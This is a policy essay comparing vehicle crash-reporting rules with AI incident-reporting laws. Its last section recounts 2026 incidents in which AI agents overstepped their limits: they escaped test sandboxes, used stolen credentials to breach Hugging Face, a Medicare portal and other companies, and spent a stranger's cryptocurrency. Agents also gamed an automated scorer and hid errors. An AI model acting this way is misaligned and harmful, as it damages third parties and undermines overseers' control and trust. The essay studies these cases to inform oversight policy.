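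NHTSA can still use the reports to decide what to investigate. In October 2024 it began investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in glare, fog or dust with the company's Full Self-Driving system on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports were enough because each described the circumstances of the crash, which a quarterly count would have left out. Walters and Watkins wrote that NHTSA had also used the data to encourage several voluntary recalls. The agency says driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations, but it has not published a list of those investigations or an estimate of how much sooner it acted because of the reports.

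### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order. Staff had found that Tesla reported many crashes several months after they happened, although most of these reports were due within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Tesla had sent many of them in a single batch. It told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delay and that it had fixed the fault.

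If that explanation is right, the case resembles Honda's, where a software rule silently dropped claims for eleven years. NHTSA noticed Tesla's problem much faster, partly because each report gives the month of the crash, which makes late reports easy to spot. The crash month doesn't help NHTSA find crashes that a company never reports. NHTSA says it looks for those by checking police reports, news stories and complaints, which is more than it did for early warning reports before 2014.

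The late reports also affect any study of trends. Tesla crash counts taken from the published files before the batch arrived would have been too low, and later counts would have shown a sudden jump unrelated to how the cars were driving.

### Cruise: a report without the dragging

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, so the taxi started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

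On a video call the next morning, Cruise staff described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Later that day Cruise gave the agency a copy of the video and filed the one-day report that the order then required. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out everything that happened after the car first stopped.

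A follow-up report on 11 October also left out the dragging. Cruise first included it in a report on 3 November, according to its consent order with NHTSA. By then NHTSA had already found the omission by watching the video, which it said it had requested from the company.

Cruise met the deadline, and the order's triggers worked as intended, but the written report left out the defect: the car moved off with a person underneath. Anyone who read only that report would have learned that the car hit a woman whom another driver had thrown in front of it, and might reasonably have concluded that no software could have avoided the collision. The video revealed the defect because it was raw evidence rather than a summary by Cruise's staff.

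California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver. The company suspended driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update the software, as Chapman (2024) reported in *NHTSA*. Three authorities later imposed financial penalties:

- NHTSA's consent order of September 2024 required Cruise to pay $1.5 million. Cruise had also found four other reports that needed more detail.
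- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record in order to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000 and avoided prosecution on condition that it complied with a three-year agreement.
- The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The federal penalty was probably close to the most NHTSA could have charged for the two incomplete reports. They stayed uncorrected for 31 and 23 days, which comes to about $1.5 million at the maximum of $27,874 a day that applied from the end of 2024. The $139 million legal ceiling matters only to a company with a great many violations. For a single misleading report, losing a state licence was a much heavier punishment than any fine.

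The consent order also required Cruise to send NHTSA information that other companies do not have to report. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many vehicles it had run, how many miles they had driven in each zip code, and any significant changes to its software. It also had to report its cars' known traffic violations, even if no one had issued a ticket. These reports could have revealed dangerous driving before a crash, but there was little time to find out whether they would, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

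### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In September 2025, the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo taxi driving around such a bus (Michigan Public, 2025). Insurance Journal reported that the taxi had stopped before moving off.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, covering about 2,000 vehicles. The opening form, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), gives "Media Reports" as the prompt. The agency's December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), confirms that the investigation began with a news report of a single incident.

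From the start, the investigators thought it highly likely that there had been earlier incidents of the same kind, because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to The Independent. The order does not require companies to report mileage.

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that by December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo robotaxis since the start of the school year. The Austin school district's count reached about two dozen by early January. On 10 December, Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has opened its own investigation.

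The order could not have revealed any of this, because it defines a crash as a physical impact, and Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents had involved a collision (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). Waymo therefore had nothing to report, however many illegal passes its cars made. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, two dozen passes would have about a 2 per cent chance of producing a reportable crash. The first report would come after 1,000 passes on average, and only once a child had been hit.

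A rule based on crashes also cannot show whether the repair worked. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin again in January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes another case on 25 March. In one of the January cases, the taxi stopped correctly, but other vehicles went past the bus. The software then queried a remote human assistant about whether the bus had its signals on, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove on. An update to the driving software might not prevent that kind of mistake. Investigators learned of it only because the school district was still watching.

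The reporting order worked as designed when a Waymo taxi hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo filed its report on 28 January 2026, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough around the school. The agency did not have to rely on television news to learn of the crash, but it learned of the danger only after a car had struck someone.

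### Why company safety studies answer a different question

Waymo argues that its cars are safer than human drivers, and its chief safety officer said the same of their behaviour around school buses. The company supports the general claim with a published comparison of injury crashes. It counts the crashes its driverless cars were in, largely from its own reports under the order, and divides them by the miles the cars drove. It finds a much lower rate than an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

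This adds the mileage that the order lacks, so it can show how often the cars hurt people on average. NHTSA says it never meant the order for such "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The reports are meant to help investigators decide whether a particular crash points to a defect. A fleet could injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers and still have a fault that makes its cars pass stopped school buses, because those passes add nothing to the injury count until a car hits a child. Waymo's average did not justify leaving that fault in place, and the company recalled the cars.

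Outsiders can look up most of the crashes in these studies in NHTSA's files but depend largely on the company for the mileage. The human crash rate is also uncertain because many drivers never report minor crashes to the police, and researchers have to estimate how many.

Measuring rare harms also requires a very long record. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have about a 30 per cent chance of covering 100 million miles without a death, so a death-free record at that distance would be only weak evidence of safety.

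### Danger before the first crash

NHTSA calls the order "an early-warning mechanism", which is a fair description for faults that cause minor crashes before serious ones. Investigators get accounts of individual crashes within days or weeks, and they can open a case after a handful of similar reports, as they did with Tesla. The agency has slightly weakened this early warning. If a self-driving car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind, its operator no longer has to report the crash when nobody is hurt and the damage is $1,000 or less. NHTSA defends the change by saying that such collisions had seldom given it useful leads.

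The order gives no warning of dangerous driving that has not yet caused a crash. For that, NHTSA depends on complaints, news stories and whatever companies choose to tell it. In the school bus case, it was lucky that someone filmed the taxi and that a school district kept count. If a fault appeared on an empty road at night, the car's own cameras might be the only record of it.

NHTSA objects to requiring reports of near misses because they would increase the burden on companies. This objection is strong if a near miss means every sudden stop, because large fleets would produce enormous numbers of reports that nobody could interpret. It is much weaker for a short list of serious violations, such as passing a stopped school bus or driving into an emergency scene, which are easy to define and should be rare. NHTSA had already written a broader reporting duty into Cruise's consent order. If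 it had applied the same duty to Waymo, it should have learned of the school bus violations within about three months, provided Waymo's own systems had recognised them.

Interference with emergency vehicles is another example. In July 2026 NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of it (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)). A taxi that blocks a fire engine may delay a rescue without touching anything, so the order would not count it. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how self-driving cars must behave on the road. These requirements could give NHTSA a list of violations for companies to report, but the agency would still have to add a duty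 to report them to the regulation that replaces the order.

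## What AI laws require developers to report

NHTSA's crash order did not cover Waymo's illegal passes of school buses, because nobody was hit. Laws on the most advanced AI models have a similar gap, whose size depends on a few phrases in their definitions. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents, and Congress is considering similar laws.

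### The laws already passed

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted its law on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

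All three states define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of the states' threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU (general-purpose models) |
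|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
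| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

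### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's developers must report "critical safety incidents". The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. New York and Illinois copied the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.
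2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception does not count.

SB 53's wording on model weights leaves out most thefts. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt as a result. By then the copy would be running on the thief's computers, where the company could not monitor it, so the company might never learn that its model was involved in the harm.

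The wording on catastrophes sets the highest bar. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. On the most natural reading, if an unsupervised model carried out a cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody, the attack would not count. An attack that did more than $1 billion of damage would count, but the government would very likely learn of it without a report.

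The threshold for reporting a loss of control is lower, since any bodily injury is enough. But AI agents mostly act on computers, where losing control of one is more likely to lead to stolen data or a disabled system than to an injury. The law also does not define "loss of control", so a developer has to decide for itself whether an agent that left its test environment for an hour counts.

Deception is the only trigger that does not require harm. The model must have deceived the developer, not just a customer, to defeat controls or monitoring, so a model that openly ignored its limits may not qualify. The developer must also conclude that the event shows a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale described above.

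Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a developer often cannot know whether these conditions hold until someone has investigated. Reports are supposed to produce that information, so the law should not require developers to have it before they report. NHTSA's screeners faced the same difficulty when their supervisor would not support an investigation until he knew the cause of the defect.

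### Deadlines and contents

California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer that finds suspicious logs on 1 March and decides on 1 May that they show a reportable deception could argue that its report is due on 16 May. New York and Illinois start their 72 hours when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which could have been in March. This difference in starting point probably matters more than the difference between 15 days and 72 hours, because Honda's missing claims show how much can depend on when a company thinks its duty begins.

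If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, it would apply to a model about to injure someone for the first time only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

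The reports can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It does not require logs, the model's instructions, earlier incidents of the same kind, or the number of tasks the model had carried out. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. Cruise's first report to NHTSA, which left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, would have fitted this format.

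The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's office consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after a critical safety incident. If the office uses this power, New York could get much better reports than California, even though both states use the same definition.

### Events inside the company

The state laws cover unreleased models. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so the requirements for reporting deception also apply to models used only inside the company. This is a strength because developers are likely to use their most capable models themselves before releasing them.

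California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to any change. A regulator could learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident occurs. But the laws do not say how thorough an assessment has to be, and Arnold and Llerena warn that a company whose duty to report depends on its own risk assessments has a reason to do fewer of them or make them less rigorous.

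Few people will see the internal-use summaries. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but do not expressly allow them to share the summaries. New York lets its office share both. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish these risk assessments, but the legislature dropped the requirement.

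Europe's rules are less clear about models used only inside a company. The AI Act focuses on models placed on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some that a company uses only for its own internal processes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's duties cover a model's whole life from the start of its main training run, but this applies only if the company intends to put the model on the market.

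### What Europe counts as serious

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Harm still triggers reporting, but the threshold is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

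The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying its own weights out of the company. They must report such a breach even if no one is hurt, so in this respect the Code covers precursors, meaning dangerous events that come before harm.

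The Code also calls for much more information than the states do. A signatory's report should describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs, and include any related patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. Near-miss data would have been very useful in the Cobalt case, where it contained the explanation for the crashes. However, the Code calls for this data only after a serious incident.

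Separate rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and infrastructure failures. The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not delay the reporting duty for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026.

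### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The July text no longer requires injury for three of the four reporting triggers: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control and deception of the developer.

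The sponsors added deception after leaving it out of an earlier draft, which, like the later version, did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The addition was an improvement because a model that hides its behaviour makes every other trigger harder to detect.

This table compares the laws on events in which nobody is hurt. The EU column assumes that the developer has signed the Code.

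| Event | Three state laws | EU | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | No report | Report within 5 days | Report within 72 hours |
| A model escapes its developer's control | No report, unless it also deceived the developer | Report if it involves a serious cybersecurity breach | Report within 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No report for deception alone | Report within 72 hours |
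| A model's cyberattack does $100 million of damage | No report, unless it also deceived the developer | Report | Report if it counts as loss of control |

Even the July text left most of a report's contents to later regulations and gave officials no power to demand documents after receiving one. The bill also lacked its forerunner's whistleblower protections.

The July version would also have overridden new state laws on incident reporting, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill. The bill's broader reporting triggers would have replaced the states' narrower ones, but it might also have eliminated New York's and Illinois's penalties and Illinois's audits. By early December, a revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication.

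Two other proposals rely less on developers to recognise and report an incident. Transformer reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) seems to describe the same bill.

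An evaluator inside the company could notice a near miss that staff had classified as routine. A reporting rule can't guarantee this. Approval before release would help less with incidents involving internal models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it passed quickly, the state laws and the EU would remain the main sources of reports until well into 2028.

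### Penalties and checks

The three states' laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they penalize only large developers for failing to do so. A well-funded company with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, hide an incident and face no fine under these laws.

The state fines are small for large developers. A penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and much less for the biggest companies. California's bill originally allowed $10 million. The EU's limit would be $300 million for a company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion, more than four times what Honda paid for eleven years of missing reports. A company that compared the state fines with the cost of bad publicity might reasonably decide to risk not reporting an incident.

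The more serious weakness is that violations are likely to go undetected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. NHTSA had much the same problem before 2014.

Illinois requires the most checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and may have no financial interest in the company. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to its section on safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but not to its section on incident reports. The audit should still cover incidents indirectly,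 because each framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them. Auditors could therefore find a badly designed process like Honda's, but the law does not require them to search the logs for events the company failed to report.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to name three contacts for the regulator's questions. This is a small safeguard against what happened at Honda, where nobody replied to NHTSA's question in 2012.

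### The case for narrow triggers

California's definition is narrow because the legislature limited some of the broader categories in an earlier version of the bill to events that actually cause harm "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose it unless it changed. Anthropic supported it.

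The burden of reporting is the weakest argument for narrow triggers when the report is so short. NHTSA's estimates for its crash order work out to about two hours per report, and the order requires far more information than California does. Much of the work of reporting an AI incident would be finding it and deciding whether it qualifies, and a definition with several disputed conditions makes that harder.

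The volume of reports is a better argument for limiting what developers must report. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted as deception, regulators could receive thousands of reports they had no time to read. This is a good reason to keep some test of seriousness for deception, but not to exclude the theft of weights, which should be rare and easy to recognise.

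Security is also a concern, because a report explaining how a model escaped could help someone else exploit the same weakness. The states therefore exempt reports from public records laws and restrict access to them. This secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to spot problems. They found the jump in Mercedes-Benz claims in NHTSA's public files, but a yearly anonymised summary would not let them find a similar pattern in AI incidents.

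Developers that test thoroughly also need some protection, because they will find more dangerous behaviour than those that do not and may then have to report more. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception deals with part of this problem. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies could not avoid reports by testing less, and would consider letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. NHTSA's experience with counts is a reason not to combine them.

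### The case for broad triggers

Supporters of broader triggers argue mainly that reports are most useful before harm occurs. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if no one is injured. They would also include unexpected events, security failures, and signs of advanced abilities in areas like biology and hacking. Their test is whether the information would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. This test suits a technology whose dangers are still poorly understood, but it is too vague to enforce on its own. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to write and update the detailed rules.

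Others support broader reporting because they do not trust what companies choose to disclose. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote that AI companies "have not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding federal standards.

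Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more favourable to California's approach because it produces evidence for later rules while governments are still unsure what to require. But they conclude that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A definition that leaves out most near misses undermines the law's main purpose, which is to produce evidence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a developer does not have to send every report quickly or in full. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a short notice first when a detailed report would interfere with containing an incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. A regulator could then set broad triggers without asking engineers to write a long account while a model was still uncontained.

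## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of the reporting laws

California's reporting duty had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. None of these events seems to have met California's definition of a critical safety incident. The public has therefore learned about them mostly from companies that chose to disclose them, from victims and from outside researchers.

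### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well agents running on its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents began getting online on 8 July and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used the credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they gained administrator-level control of some servers and copied private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

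Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but did not know who was behind it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a report went to the authorities before either company understood what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, agents' activity inside OpenAI's network set off its alarm. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

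The best independent evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

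OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June onward, which left out those of May. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. METR did not check OpenAI's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the earlier warnings.

### How long each case took to come out

OpenAI's agents also reached Australian government systems, and this took far longer to emerge. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government e-mails to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It e-mailed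 the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The government also took time to react. Staff read the e-mail about a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the e-mail. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first message. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, when *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also be affected.

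OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But about 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the e-mail passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and 29 passed afterwards. A law with a 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, would have shortened the delay by about 26 days.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three similar cases in which they had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a test environment run by an outside partner was connected to the internet by mistake. The earliest cases dated from April, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*.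 In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July. Two had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it went public three days later.

A fourth case came to light afterwards, and Anthropic assessed all four in September. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with much wider access than METR had at OpenAI. Anthropic's September assessment left out a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported on 4 August. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*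 (2026).

Outsiders discovered one of OpenAI's cases. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the evidence on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The wiki's administrator was already deleting the agents' pages by 19 June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

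OpenAI then set up a disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described the first six cases, published in September. The cases included models hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala). On 6 October, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive as saying that none of the cases still to be disclosed was as severe as those already public.

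Within days, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, bringing the total to 19, and rated two of the four "critical". All four had happened in June, but OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet to complete a task. The 19 incidents occurred between January and 6 October, most of them in May or June.

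The table gives the time from each event to its public disclosure.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earliest break-ins | April | Anthropic, in a search in July | 30 July | At least 13 weeks |
| OpenAI agents' posts on the German wiki | By 19 June | The wiki's administrator | 4 September | At least 11 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | 14 weeks |
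| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | Mid-October | About 16 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 10 days |

Hugging Face was quick because it detected the intruder itself and published what it knew. The Australian agency and at least two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing, so detecting these cases depended on the developer searching its own records.

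Less is public about the other two companies. Meta disclosed a similar case within days of OpenAI's announcement, and CNN reported in August that Meta's model had hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### The warnings of May and June

OpenAI's report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe a series of smaller events of the same kind before the break-in:

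- **8 May.** An agent with a task it could not complete offline tried to get around OpenAI's controls and reach the internet. It failed.
- **12 and 13 May.** Agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. One used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file.
- **26 May.** Agents reached the internet. Some used six exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. Around this time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
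- **26 and 27 June.** Agents gained administrator rights over the software store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **4 to 8 July.** The agents' activity crashed the store. Staff found the takeover, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were online again the next day.

The first forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff saw thus came about six weeks before the attack, and the alarm came two weeks before it. Like the July attack, the May events involved tasks that agents could not complete, notes between agents, strangers' credentials and the same outside company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI has no evidence that its agents' use of Hugging Face in May was connected to the break-in. OpenAI could also have identified the risky tasks in advance. Before July, 198 of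 the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen it in May. Similarly, in 2007 NHTSA's crash investigators had a study that mentioned the Cobalt's ignition switch, but the office deciding whether to investigate did not review it. The 27 June decision was a different failure, because staff knew that agents were misusing the system and let them continue. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

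### Would sharing have given warning?

Anthropic's response to OpenAI's announcement is the best evidence that sharing works. Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and a week later it had found and disclosed three break-ins, some three months old. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were getting online without permission, Anthropic would have had a reason to search about eight weeks earlier. That would have been too late for the April cases, but it might have prevented later ones.

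Hugging Face might also have benefited. If OpenAI had told the company in May that its agents were using exposed credentials there, Hugging Face could have looked for other exposed credentials and cancelled them before July. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise what its agents were doing.

On the other hand, much was already public. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a restricted test environment and contacted the researcher who had told it to try to escape, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). In May, METR published a catalogue of 44 cases of agents knowingly overstepping their instructions. They included an OpenAI model that tried to hack METR's own systems and an Anthropic model that escaped onto the open internet, as 80,000 Hours noted after the break-in. OpenAI had also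 described early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, according to a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

None of this seems to have led to a search like the one Anthropic carried out in July. Anthropic began that search only after a specific attack on a named victim, probably because it then knew exactly what to look for. This is only one example, but it suggests that developers need prompt accounts of particular events as well as general lists of misbehaviour.

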